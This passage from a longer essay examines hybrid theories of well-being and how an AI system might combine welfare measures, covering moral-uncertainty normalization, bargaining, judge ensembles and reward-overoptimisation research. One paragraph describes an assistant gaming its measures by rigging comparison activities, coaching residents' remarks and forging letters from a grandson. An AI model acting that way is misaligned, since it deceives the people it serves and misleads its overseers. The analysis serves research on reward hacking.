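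Woodard points out that Parfit fails to distinguish two assumptions here. The first, additivity, is that the value of a whole is the sum of what its parts contribute. The second, independence, is that each part's contribution does not depend on the other parts. Woodard's toy theory is additive, because well-being is the contribution of enjoyment plus that of worth, but it violates independence, because each contribution grows with the other factor. So one can reject the subtraction argument without giving up additivity.

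### Thresholds and discounts

Sarch surveys several structures for a theory on which a person's welfare depends on two lifetime totals, her happiness and her success in worthwhile projects.

Sarch starts by adding pleasure and success, but rejects the sum because of cases like that of Jerry and Kerry. Jerry gets enormous pleasure, X, from reading *Trash Magazine*, and achieves practically nothing. Kerry gets X/4 of pleasure from similar reading, and has X/4 of success. The sum gives Jerry X and Kerry X/2, but Sarch does not believe that Jerry's life is twice as good, or clearly better at all. He also denies that enough success could make a life without pleasure remarkably good. But he does not want to simply multiply the two, because he thinks that success without pleasure and pleasure without success each have some value.

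His second structure sets a minimum level of happiness, a minimum level of success, and a level of welfare that makes a life minimally good. The welfare of a person above both minimums is roughly the sum of her happiness and success. A person below either minimum cannot have a minimally good life, although more of the other factor always brings her closer to one. This handles Jerry's case, but it makes welfare jump when a person crosses a minimum. Suppose that both minimums are 3 and that a minimally good life scores 6. Someone with 100 units of happiness and 2.9 units of success scores less than 6. If her success rises to 3.1, her score jumps to about 103, which Sarch concedes is odd.

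The structure he prefers, the Discount/Inflation Theory, removes the jump. Welfare is again the sum of contributions from happiness and success. If a person's success is exactly at the threshold, her happiness is neither discounted nor inflated. Below the threshold, each further unit of happiness adds less than the one before, though always something, and the discount is steeper the less successful she is. Above the threshold, each further unit adds more than the one before. The contribution from success depends on happiness in the same way. Sarch's 2012 article, *Multi-Component Theories of Well-Being and Their Structure*, also favours this theory.

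The discount makes it hard for Jerry to have a very good life. Whether such a life is impossible for him depends on how quickly the extra units lose their value. If their total value grows logarithmically, for example, each unit adds less than the one before, but the total has no upper limit. The inflation is harder to justify, because it implies that a successful person's thousandth unit of happiness does more for her than her tenth, whereas people usually think additional happiness matters most to those who have little.

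Totals for whole lives are also a problem because they don't show whether people enjoy the good things in their lives. Sarch considers Jack, who loves *Trash Magazine* and succeeds joylessly at worthwhile projects, and Jill, who has the same amounts of pleasure and success but takes her pleasure in the projects. Their totals match, so they get the same score. Sarch accepts this result and thinks Jill is at most slightly better off. For Adams or Kagan, however, what matters is whether the pleasure is taken *in* the good thing, so they would have to apply a function to each episode and then add up the results. Suppose the pleasure and the success are worth 5 units each. The product gives both Jack and Jill 25 when applied to totals. When it is applied to episodes, Jill still gets 25 but Jack gets 0, because his magazine has no worth and his projects bring no enjoyment. Of the four functions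 in the table, only the sum gives the same results for totals and episodes.

### Degrees of pleasure, worth and possession

In *Well-being as enjoying the good*, Kagan (2009) considers three quantities that could affect how much well-being an episode yields: how much pleasure the person takes, how valuable the good is, and how fully she possesses it. For example, an amateur who half understands a theory may enjoy that knowledge as much as an astronomer who has mastered the theory.

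Worth and possession can depend on each other. Woodard suggests that the value of knowledge varies both with how well someone knows a thing and with how much the thing matters. Learning more about the structure of the universe adds more value than learning more about Audrey Hepburn's favourite colour. On this view, G is already the output of a hybrid theory that combines two objective factors, before enjoyment is counted.

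Making possession a third multiplier would be a mistake, at least for theorists who agree with Kagan about another case. He imagines stopping to admire a grove of redwoods that does not belong to him in any sense. If well-being were E × G × possession, the redwoods would add nothing to his well-being, however beautiful they were and however much he enjoyed them. Mathison reports that Kagan does not think possession is required. A theorist who agrees can let possession raise the value of an episode without making that value zero when possession is absent.

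### The friend and the two concerts

Heathwood's *Welfare* (2010) uses the case of the Madonna fan to argue that hybrid theories remain somewhat paternalistic. The case is also a good test of the four functions. Suppose her enjoyment would be 9 from Madonna's music and 3 from Davis's, and the theory rates the worth of Madonna's music at 2 and Davis's at 10.

| Concert | E | G | E + G | E × G | Minimum | E + G + EG |
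|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madonna | 9 | 2 | 11 | 18 | 2 | 29 |
| Miles Davis | 3 | 10 | 13 | 30 | 3 | 43 |

All four functions rank hearing Davis higher for her. The ranking reverses when the worth of Madonna's music rises above 3 for the minimum, about 3.3 for the product, 3.4 for the fourth function and 4 for the sum. So the objection depends on letting a difference in worth outweigh a large difference in enjoyment, and not much on which of these functions a theorist chooses.

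A defender might reply that a reward should respect what the friend wants, and that choosing Davis seems wrong because it is disrespectful, not because it would benefit her less. This reply fits poorly with Heathwood's description, since he stipulates that we want to give her the evening that is best *for her*.

Woodard replies that a hybrid theory can give enjoyment priority. For example, worth could increase the value of enjoyment by at most half, as in E × (1 + G/20), with G running from 0 to 10. Madonna then scores 9.9 and Davis 4.5, and Madonna would still score higher if her music had no worth. But the same function gives the life of idle pleasure 10 and the balanced life only 4.8. Giving enjoyment more priority makes Madonna a more secure choice for the friend's evening, and also brings the theory closer to hedonism and weakens its objection to a life spent on worthless pleasures.

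### When the values are negative

A theory of well-being should also cover what is bad for people, but the product gives implausible results in those cases. Suppose someone feels pain of −2 at an evil of −3, such as the death of her dog. The product of two negative numbers is positive, so her well-being goes up by 6, and it would go up by 60 if the evil were ten times worse.

The fourth function has the same defect in a milder form, since it gives −2 − 3 + 6 = +1, although Woodard's sketch covers only zero and positive amounts. The sum gives a sensible −5. The minimum gives −3, but it would also give −3 if she were indifferent to the death or delighted by it, which is a strange result for a theory meant to make a person's attitudes matter.

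The product also gives no value to harmless pleasures in things of zero worth. Delaney discusses multiplying the pleasure by N + 1 instead of N, where N is the value of its object. Ajay's drink then counts, but a pleasure in something slightly bad, at −1, now counts for nothing, and the grieving dog owner still gains, since −2 × −2 = +4. Delaney concludes that hybrid theories have no obvious solution even to the problem of harmless pleasures.

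Kagan's remedy, as Mathison describes it, is a rule that pain can never be good for the person who feels it, whatever the pain is about. This rules out the +6 but doesn't specify how bad the grief is. Mathison also argues that the rule changes the theory. If pain is bad for someone simply because it is pain, then one factor is enough for ill-being, and joint necessity no longer holds.

Hurka offers a way to keep part of what the product implies. He thinks grief at a real loss may have some value as a fitting response, but that the pain is also bad as pain, and the loss may be bad too. These values count separately, and the bad ones can outweigh the good one. The grieving owner might score −2 for the pain, −3 for the loss and +1 for the fitting response, a total of −4. This answer is believable, but it comes largely from adding the values rather than multiplying them.

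Mathison argues more broadly that hybrid theories are implausible as accounts of ill-being, whatever their merits as accounts of well-being. If well-being comes from a fitting attitude to something good, he reasons, ill-being should come from an unfitting attitude to something bad, such as pleasure in one's own failure. On the joint necessity version, only such attitudes make a person badly off, so a woman crying over her dead dog has no ill-being, because her grief is fitting. The same is true of a man who is angry to discover that someone is manipulating him. Mathison also imagines a vicious Romeo who is delighted because he thinks Juliet is dead. If she is only asleep, the evil he delights in does not exist, and the theory implies that his delight isn't bad for him.

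A hybrid theorist could define ill-being differently. If well-being is enjoying the good, perhaps ill-being is suffering from the bad, which makes the grieving owner a central case rather than an exception. But on this view the manipulated man is no worse off until he finds out, and the vicious Romeo is never badly off, so it still can't account for some of Mathison's verdicts.

Weaker hybrid theories avoid these results by allowing pain, or an objective bad, to count by itself. Mathison objects that the special value of the whole then seems to disappear. He finds it plausible that a good worth +1 and a fitting attitude worth +1 could together be worth +20, but not that two bads worth −1 each could together be worth −20. His example is a woman who holds an unjustified false belief about climate change, worth −10, and takes pleasure in it, worth another −10. He has no clear intuition that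 the combination is worse than −20. He concludes that a hybrid theorist about well-being should simply add up the bads when measuring ill-being. This is less tidy than a single formula, but a theory on which each bad counts by itself while goods have to be combined would explain why it is easier, as he thinks, to be badly off than well off.

### Balance without organic unities

A pluralist can also explain why a balanced life seems better than a one-sided one. On what Hurka calls the balancing view, the less a person has had of a good, the more it is worth relative to another good. If someone has had much more pleasure than knowledge, they gain more from a little knowledge than from a lot more pleasure.

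A simple function with this property is √E + √G. It gives the balanced life 4 and each of the one-sided lives about 3.2, and the lopsided life ties with the balanced one at 4. Each good contributes independently of the other, so there is no organic unity, but balance still raises well-being because each good has diminishing returns. The function also explains why the joyless achiever's life seems so bleak, since his first unit of pleasure would add 1 and his eleventh unit of achievement only about 0.15. Hurka admits that balancing does not rule out an ideal life of pure pleasure if the pleasure is immense. With square roots, a life of idle pleasure overtakes the balanced life once E passes 16, compared with 8 for the plain sum.

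Hurka doubts that the combination has any extra value. Suppose a person who knows a great deal and takes pleasure in knowing it scores 10, and would score 6 with the knowledge alone. If a fitting pleasure like Aristotle's is worth 4 without the knowledge, there is no extra value, and if it is worth 1, the extra value is 3. Hurka asks how anyone could rule out that the missing pleasure accounts for the whole 4-point difference.

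Hurka supports this suspicion with cases about other people. Suppose someone is pleased because she believes that another person is happy. If her belief is true, there are two good things, the happiness and the kind pleasure. Hurka doubts that the match between them is a third. He also thinks that when someone takes malicious pleasure in another's pain, the situation is worse if the pain is real than if it is imaginary, but only by the badness of the pain itself. If there is no extra value in these cases, he sees little reason to expect any when someone takes pleasure in her own knowledge. Hurka allows that others may not share these intuitions, or may think that a person's own good works differently.

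This is harder to settle because, among lives that contain both enjoyment (E) and worth (G), the product E × G gives the same ranking as log E + log G. Taking the logarithm of the product turns it into that sum without changing the order. The product makes the value of a life entirely organic, while the sum adds separate goods with diminishing returns, so judgements about which of two such lives is better can't decide between them. To show that the extra value is real, a hybrid theorist needs judgements about how *much* better one life is than another, or about lives that lack enjoyment or worth altogether, and Hooker and Raz already disagree about lives like that.

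## From a theory of well-being to a set of measures

So far, the product and the minimum have been claims about what well-being is. A designer can use the same functions to combine scores from real measures, but which function is right depends on why she has several measures.

### Three reasons for using several measures

A designer may believe that well-being has more than one necessary component, such as enjoyment and worth. If so, a measure of enjoyment and a measure of goods each cover one condition, and no amount of enjoyment makes up for a complete lack of worth. The objective should then combine the two measures by taking their product or their minimum.

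She may instead be unsure which theory of well-being is true, and hedge against being wrong by including a measure for each theory in which she has some credence, or degree of belief. She could then combine the measures using an average weighted by credence, the outcome of an imagined bargain between advocates of the theories, or maximin, which selects the plan whose lowest score is highest.

Or she may have several inaccurate instruments for one quantity, such as two nurses and a wristband that all estimate a resident's mood. Averaging is right here, because independent errors partly cancel. Taking the minimum would select the instrument that erred furthest on the low side, and adding more instruments would push the result lower.

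Suppose a plan scores 8, 8 and 1. If these are three readings of one resident's mood, the 1 is probably a measurement error. If they measure three things that a good life must contain, the plan is poor. If they come from three rival theories, the importance of the 1 depends on how likely its theory is to be true. An AI can't tell from the numbers alone which of these situations it is in.

The sum, the product and the minimum belong to one family of rules, which Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, describe for groups of people with conflicting interests. In its usual form, the family selects the option with the highest value of

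$$\sum_i \frac{u_i^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},$$

where the scores u are positive and α is the degree of aversion to unequal scores. Setting α to 0 gives the sum. As α approaches 1 the ranking becomes that of the product, and as α grows without limit it becomes that of the minimum.

Moore and colleagues asked people to pick the best compromise in cases where the sum and the product rank proposals differently. In one case, a proposal would save two groups $101 each per medical visit and a third group $1, while another would save every group $51. The first proposal has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the second has the higher product. Participants strongly preferred the proposals with the higher product. Moore and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people preferred the sum to the minimum, so popular opinion seems to lie somewhere between those two measures.

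This is weak evidence about how to combine measures of one person's welfare. People may like the product because it is fair to each group, but *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) points out that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly.

### Uncertainty about which theory is true

Taking the minimum score is a bad way to handle this kind of uncertainty, because it ignores credence. Suppose the designers of the care-home assistant have 1 percent credence in an ascetic theory on which comfort is bad for people, and every decent plan scores 0 or 1 on this theory. If the assistant must reject plans whose lowest score is below 3, it rejects every decent plan. If it instead maximizes the lowest score, the ascetic theory determines almost every choice, since its score is nearly always the lowest. Multiplying each score by credence before taking the minimum is even worse,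 because an 8 from the ascetic theory would become 0.08, and the theory would set the minimum even for plans that score well on it.

A credence-weighted average avoids this. Philosophers call the general approach maximizing expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given theory. MacAskill and colleagues use it to argue for promoting objective goods. Some theories of well-being imply that knowledge or the appreciation of beauty makes a life better in itself, and none implies that it makes a life worse, so a person who is unsure which theory is right should give these goods some weight. The argument is persuasive when promoting these goods doesn't make anyone worse off according to the other theories. It doesn't settle whether to adopt Plan C, because the plan's compulsory classes make the residents miserable.

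To settle that, the assistant must compare a loss of pleasure according to hedonism with a gain in knowledge according to an objective list theory, but the theories share no unit. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) notes that if one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second gets undue weight. Scoring every measure from 0 to 10, as in the care-home table, hides this problem without solving it.

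Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best option as equally good and every theory's worst option as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues show that this gives some theories far too much influence. In their example, Sophie has 99 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from saving 10 billion lives down to forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. She has 1 percent credence in an absolutist theory that puts every wrong act, including lying, at or near the bottom of its scale. Lockhart's rule makes a lie as bad on the second theory as the 10 billion lives of agony are on the first. The rule therefore forbids Sophie from lying to a murderer at her door to save her family, and it would do so even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001 percent. So an average can also let a very improbable theory determine the decision if the scales are badly matched.

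MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalize the theories' variance, a measure of how widely each theory's scores spread around their mean. To do this, they subtract a theory's mean score from its score for each option and divide the result by the standard deviation of its scores. They argue that this gives each theory equal influence. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on a choice, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from doing that.

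Suppose the designers in the care-home example have 25 percent credence in hedonism, 25 percent in a desire theory and 50 percent in an objective list theory. They treat each plan's scores for mood, requests and goods as its value under those three theories, respectively. The table also includes a fourth option, neglect, which scores 2 for mood, 0 for requests and 2 for goods.

| Plan | Average of raw scores | Normalized, without neglect | Normalized, with neglect |
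|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary good care | 6.00 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| B: sedating entertainment | 5.25 | −0.06 | 0.20 |
| C: strict improvement programme | 6.25 | −0.04 | 0.44 |
| Neglect | 1.50 | n/a | −1.04 |

The average of the raw scores favours C. Among the original three plans, the scores for requests vary less than the others, so normalizing stretches them and gives the desire theory more influence. That theory rates C lowest, so A wins. Adding neglect as a fourth plan spreads out the scores for requests, so the desire theory loses influence and C wins again. But no theory here ranks neglect above any other plan, so adding it should not change which plan wins.

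Ecoffet and Lehman found the same defect in agents they trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn reward. The agents acted in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Ecoffet and Lehman divided credence between utilitarianism and a deontological theory that counts only the harm an agent causes. They then added a "doomsday" action that would harm many people and that neither theory would ever recommend. This often changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, because the new action increased the variance of the utilitarian scores more than that of the deontological ones.

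Their alternative, Nash voting, did not have this problem. A separate learner represents each theory and spends a fixed budget of votes, weighted by credence, on the available actions. But each learner had an incentive to spend all its votes on its favourite action, so in the basic trolley problem the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a middle option acceptable to both theories, Nash voting almost never selected it, whereas variance normalization often did. They suggest that some such trade-off is unavoidable. By Arrow's impossibility theorem, any deterministic voting rule that respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options makes one voter a dictator.

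One remedy is to calculate the variance across all the decisions someone might face, rather than only the options in the current one. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* recommends this, partly because normalizing within each decision can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But someone must then assign a probability to every set of options that might arise. MacAskill and colleagues add that the options need sizes, because otherwise splitting one option into two near-copies changes the variance. Both points matter for an AI that draws up its own plans, since it could change the result just by adding options to its list.

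### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explore a method that needs no common scale. They treat the theories as parties to a negotiation and adapt a standard solution from bargaining theory, choosing the option a that maximizes

$$\prod_i \big(u_i(a)-d_i\big)^{p_i}.$$

Here u is a theory's score for the option, p is the credence in that theory, and d is the theory's score for the disagreement point, the outcome if the parties reach no deal. Multiplying one theory's scores by a thousand scales every option's result equally, so the ranking does not change.

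Because credences are exponents, an improbable theory usually has little influence. At 1 percent credence, increasing a theory's gain from 1 to 10 raises the product by only about 2 percent. But a gain of zero makes the whole product zero. Suppose each theory's disagreement point is the lowest score it gives any of the three care-home plans. Plan B has the lowest score for goods, so its product is zero even if the designers have only 1 percent credence in the objective list theory.

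Greaves and Cotton-Barratt soften this veto by allowing lotteries between options. If the designers divide the other 99 percent of their credence equally between hedonism and the desire theory, the best lottery selects B with a probability of about 97 percent and A otherwise. This lottery is a more reasonable response to a 1 percent doubt than ruling B out, but bargaining still won't protect the residents from sedation if the designers are confident of the wrong theories.

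One objection to bargaining concerns its use of lotteries. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a donor, James, who is torn between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare. Many people in his position want to split the money rather than toss a coin for it. Bargaining can justify a split, but it rates giving everything to the winner of a suitably weighted coin toss just as highly. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes a version in which each theory's representative receives a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that theory. A care home could divide its afternoons this way, but not a decision that it can make only once.

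Another problem is that the result depends on how one divides up decisions. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to donate to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between common-sense morality, on which the first choice matters far more, and utilitarianism, on which the second does. If she bargains over each choice separately, she should toss a coin for each, but if she bargains over both together, she can follow common-sense morality on the first and utilitarianism on the second. An assistant that plans meals and activities separately could therefore reach different decisions from one that plans whole days, even with identical scores and credences.

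The disagreement point, which is the outcome if talks fail, is also hard to justify. Theories don't actually negotiate, so the designer has to invent one, and a bad choice can let an improbable theory determine the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, but they treat the question as open in the published version of the paper. Both methods handle improbable theories better than the minimum does, but the designer still has to choose a set of options for one and a disagreement point for the other, and more accurate measures of welfare won't settle either choice.

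### Enjoying the poem or the chocolate

If a hybrid theory is true, a designer with accurate measures of both enjoyment and objective goods still needs to know whether people enjoy the goods they have. Hurka imagines someone who reads poetry, which gives her no pleasure, while enjoying a piece of chocolate. She has an objective good and pleasure at the same time, but a hybrid theory requires her to take pleasure in the poetry itself.

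The chocolate eater is a harder case than Sarch's Jack, who enjoys his magazine at one time and succeeds joylessly at another. Scoring each episode separately reveals the problem in Jack's case, because none of his episodes contains both factors. The chocolate eater passes this test because her enjoyment and the poetry occur in the same episode. If her enjoyment is 8 and the worth of the poetry is 8, the product is 64 and the minimum is 8, the same as for someone who loves the poem. An assistant that maximized either score could serve sweets at every poetry reading and never look for a poem that the residents like.

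A measure of the link between enjoyment and its object would catch this only if it tested whether the pleasure depends on the good. Kagan requires the two to be "properly connected". Hurka takes this to mean at least that they occur together and, plausibly, that the good causes the pleasure. The home could test for causation by keeping the chocolate and changing the activity. If a resident's enjoyment is 8 with chocolate and poetry, and 7 with chocolate and sorting buttons, the poetry accounts for about 1 point. The assistant would then combine that 1, rather than the 8, with the worth of the poetry.

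*A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward* (Chew, Blain and colleagues, 2021) introduces a tool that might help with such estimates. It measures the affective value of particular experiences, such as playing a musical instrument without errors. This is closer to what a hybrid theorist needs than a general mood score.

Showing that an activity causes pleasure is not enough, however, because the pleasure may not be a response to what makes the activity good. Hurka notes that a person may be pleased to be reading poetry only because it will impress a potential sexual partner. The poetry causes her pleasure, but she values it only as a means. An interviewer could ask what she liked about the reading, or whether she would carry on if nobody knew. Her answers would help show whether she enjoys what makes poetry good, but they depend on her being honest and understanding her own motives.

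An assistant under optimization pressure could game any of these measures. It could make the button-sorting session unpleasant, so that poetry seems to add more. It could learn which remarks count as evidence of appreciation and prompt residents to make them, or even reshape what they like. It could also supply a sham good. Hurka points out that a hybrid theory requires the pleasure to be directed at its object and the object to exist. Suppose a resident treasures letters she believes are from her grandson, when the assistant wrote them. She takes pleasure in the right thing, and would say so in any interview, but the affection she enjoys is not there. Detecting this requires checking on the grandson, since no measure of her state of mind can reveal it.

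### How existing instruments combine their parts

Psychologists already collect some of this information. In the day reconstruction method, people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each. Researchers then weight the ratings by how long each episode lasted. White and Dolan (2009), in *Accounting for the Richness of Daily Activities*, added ratings of how rewarding people thought each activity was. According to First Things' *does having children make us happy* (2009), 625 people completed the online questionnaire and described about ten episodes each.

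The two ratings differed for some of the most important parts of people's days. Work and time with children were relatively low in pleasure, but according to the British Psychological Society's summary, work ranked highest for reward, with time with children not far behind. Commuting was low on both. White and Dolan conclude that activities such as work contribute to overall well-being because people find them rewarding, even though they bring only modest pleasure. This reasoning lets a high score for reward compensate for a low one for pleasure, so it suits a pluralist theory better than joint necessity.

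The reward rating comes closer to measuring the link than a mood score does, because it is about the activity itself. But it records the person's own opinion of the activity and provides no independent check on its worth. Kraut's icicle fanatic, for example, would presumably rate his winters as highly rewarding.

National dashboards of well-being often don't combine their measures. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile they find the things they do, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious they felt, and publishes the four results separately. The OECD's Better Life Index covered eleven topics and let visitors to its website set the weights, so it was a weighted average with no official weights. Separate results are useful to a minister, who can weigh them using other knowledge, but an AI that has to rank thousands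 of plans needs a rule for combining them. If its designers don't supply one, its training will produce one without anyone choosing it.

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) specifies a rule for combining several measures. Its Flourishing AI Benchmark uses 1,229 questions to assess how well language models support people in seven areas of life: character, relationships, happiness, purpose, health, finances, and faith or spirituality. Other language models judge the answers, and the seven scores are combined using a geometric mean, which is the seventh root of their product. Hilliard and colleagues chose this method to encourage balanced performance.

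The geometric mean penalizes imbalance only mildly unless a score is close to zero. A model that scores 80 in six areas and 20 in the seventh has a geometric mean of about 66, compared with an ordinary average of 71 and a minimum of 20. A zero in any area makes the geometric mean zero.

Whether that is the right rule depends again on why there are seven areas. If each were necessary for well-being, multiplying the scores would be appropriate, but then a person with no faith or spirituality would have no well-being, which few people would accept. If the seven areas represent rival views about what matters, the geometric mean is the bargaining formula with equal credences and a disagreement point of zero, and Hilliard and colleagues would need a reason to give faith the same credence as health. A more modest justification is that a good adviser should be competent in every area a user might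 raise. This makes sense for a benchmark, which grades a model's answers. It would not justify using the score to measure how well users' lives are going, since a model could give excellent advice about friendship to someone who has no friends.

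## Averages and weighted sums

The simplest way to combine the care-home assistant's three scores into one is to average them. Adding them up ranks the plans in the same order. Averaging cancels some of the error in the individual scores. It also allows a high score on one measure to make up for a low score on another, which is called compensation.

### How much error cancels

Suppose that J proxies estimate the same quantity. Each proxy's error averages zero and has variance σ², and ρ is the mean correlation between the errors of two proxies. The variance of the summed errors consists of J variances and J(J−1) covariances. Averaging divides the sum by J and its variance by J², so the error of the average has variance

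$$\frac{J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2}=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\rho\,\frac{J-1}{J}\right).$$

The average of three proxies with independent errors, each with variance σ² = 1, has an error variance of 0.33. If the errors instead have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.6, the variance of the average is 0.73. Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives the effective number of proxies, J/(1 + (J−1)ρ), where J is the actual number. Here it is about 1.4, so the average of the three correlated proxies is only as accurate as an average of 1.4 independent ones.

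We can see why by splitting each proxy's error into a part that all three share and a part of its own. With a correlation of 0.6, the shared error has variance 0.6 and the separate error 0.4. Averaging reduces the 0.4 to 0.13 but leaves the 0.6 unchanged. Adding more proxies can only shrink the 0.13, so even an unlimited number would reduce error no more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent proxies would. Shared error is a mistake that all the measures make about the same option. If three nurses all mistake quietness for contentment, they will all overrate sedation, and adding a fourth who thinks the same way won't correct that.

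A smaller error variance makes a high score more informative. In the earlier example with equal variances, a plan that scored four points above the mean was only two points better on average. With the three correlated proxies, a plan with the same score would be 2.3 points better on average, and with three independent ones it would be three points better.

### Averaging against a longer search

These figures describe a typical plan, but an optimizer picks an unusual one. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a search that generates K options and selects the one with the highest average score. The selected option's overstatement is the amount by which its score exceeds its quality. If v is the variance of the average's error, the expected overstatement is at most

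$$\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

where log is the natural logarithm. Roughly, the chance that a given option's error exceeds t is at most exp(−t²/2v). Among K options, the expected number with errors that large is at most K times this, which drops below one when t passes √(2v log K). Much larger errors are therefore unlikely to turn up anywhere in the search.

For a single proxy with v = 1, the bound is 3.03 at 100 options. The table shows how much averaging lowers the bound and how many options a search would need for it to return to 3.03.

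| Proxies averaged | Error variance | Effective number | Bound at 100 options | Options at which the bound reaches 3.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 1.0 | 3.03 | 100 |
| Three, correlation 0.6 | 0.73 | 1.4 | 2.60 | about 530 |
| Unlimited, correlation 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 2.35 | about 2,150 |
| Three, independent | 0.33 | 3.0 | 1.75 | 1,000,000 |

The last column is 100 raised to the power of the effective number, so it grows quickly as the proxies become more independent. With three independent proxies, the search would have to be ten thousand times as long as with one. With three proxies that correlate at 0.6, it would have to be only about five times as long, which is a short delay for a system that needs little compute to generate plans. Gao and colleagues searched up to 60,000 candidates in their experiment.

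Actual errors can be much smaller than the bound. When Afrin and Shihab tested one and two reward models on up to 32 candidates, the largest errors averaged at most 53 percent of the bound. Overrating a plan is also not in itself a Goodhart failure, because the plan may still be the best one available.

The bound assumes that the errors have light tails, meaning that very large errors are at least as rare as they would be under a normal distribution. Afrin and Shihab warn that if this assumption is false, a calculation based on the measured variance can be far too optimistic. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explain that when a sum of independent heavy-tailed errors is large, the cause is usually one extreme error rather than several moderately large ones. Averaging three proxies with such errors divides an extreme error in one of them by three, but an extreme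 error can now occur in any of the three.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, demanding ever higher scores eventually gives options that are no better on average than unselected ones. If both have light tails and are still independent, demanding higher scores keeps improving the options. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models that appeared to have light tails, but they doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice. The care-home example also violates this assumption, because the sedation that makes Plan B a bad plan also inflates its mood score.

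### How far AI judges share their errors

How much averaging helps therefore depends heavily on ρ. Researchers have measured ρ for AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers or classify text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority.

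The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges carried only 2.18 effective votes, and at this correlation a panel of any size would carry at most about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1 percent), whereas independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one item on average. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent predicted for independent judges of the same accuracy. The best single judge scored 71.8 percent, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a designer could not have known which judge was best without the human labels.

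Using judges from different companies did not solve the problem of shared errors, since each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from two companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. People seem to share fewer errors. Kohli estimated, more roughly, that ten human labels per item would amount to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

Newer judges are more accurate, but not more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers on two sets of pairs. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.56 on one set and 0.60 on the other, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges on both sets, almost exactly as in the example above.

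On the first set, these three judges averaged 92 percent accuracy, compared with 66 percent for five small open-weight models. The leading models' mistakes had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the small models. Adding the five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading judges alone. On the second set, where the leading models had a smaller advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate of those tested. The effective number measures how independent the judges are, so adding weak judges to increase it may make the panel less accurate.

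A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns automatically generated product labels for online shops, 21 judge configurations had only about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel outperformed every judge in it. In all three studies, the judges graded a fixed set of items, so none tested what happens when a system searches for answers that the panel will overrate.

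### Panels under optimization

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues published an early study of that question, *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained five language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, and then turned each into a reward model five times with different seeds. They formed panels of five from the resulting 25 reward models. Some panels combined reward models built from five different language models, while others combined five built from the same one.

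In one test, best-of-n sampling chose summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared them with the original system's summaries. The chosen summary won 90 percent of the time when it was picked by a panel of reward models that had differed from the start of training, 87.3 percent when the panel's members had differed only in the final stage, and 85.3 percent when a single reward model picked it. The mean was usually the best rule for combining the panel's scores, or close to it.

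But averaging did not remove flaws that every panel member scored highly. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant against a panel, about half of its answers were lists, compared with 8 percent in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and a system trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers.

Small differences between panel members may add little. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) replaced three separate reward models with three scoring layers on one shared model and found similar performance in a small test. This may be because even separate reward models make many of the same mistakes when they are built from the same base model.

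Afrin and Shihab compared six rules directly. They had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and five judges scored the answers. On 120 problems reserved for the final test, each rule chose one answer per problem:

| Rule | Correct answers chosen, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE, a method that models influences common to all judges | 11 |
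| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Mean weighted to minimize error variance | 13 |

Choosing answers by the mean of all five judges on the panel gave about three more correct answers per hundred problems than the average single judge (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced overstatement by 0.107 points (interval 0.080 to 0.139). No other rule clearly improved quality over the plain mean.

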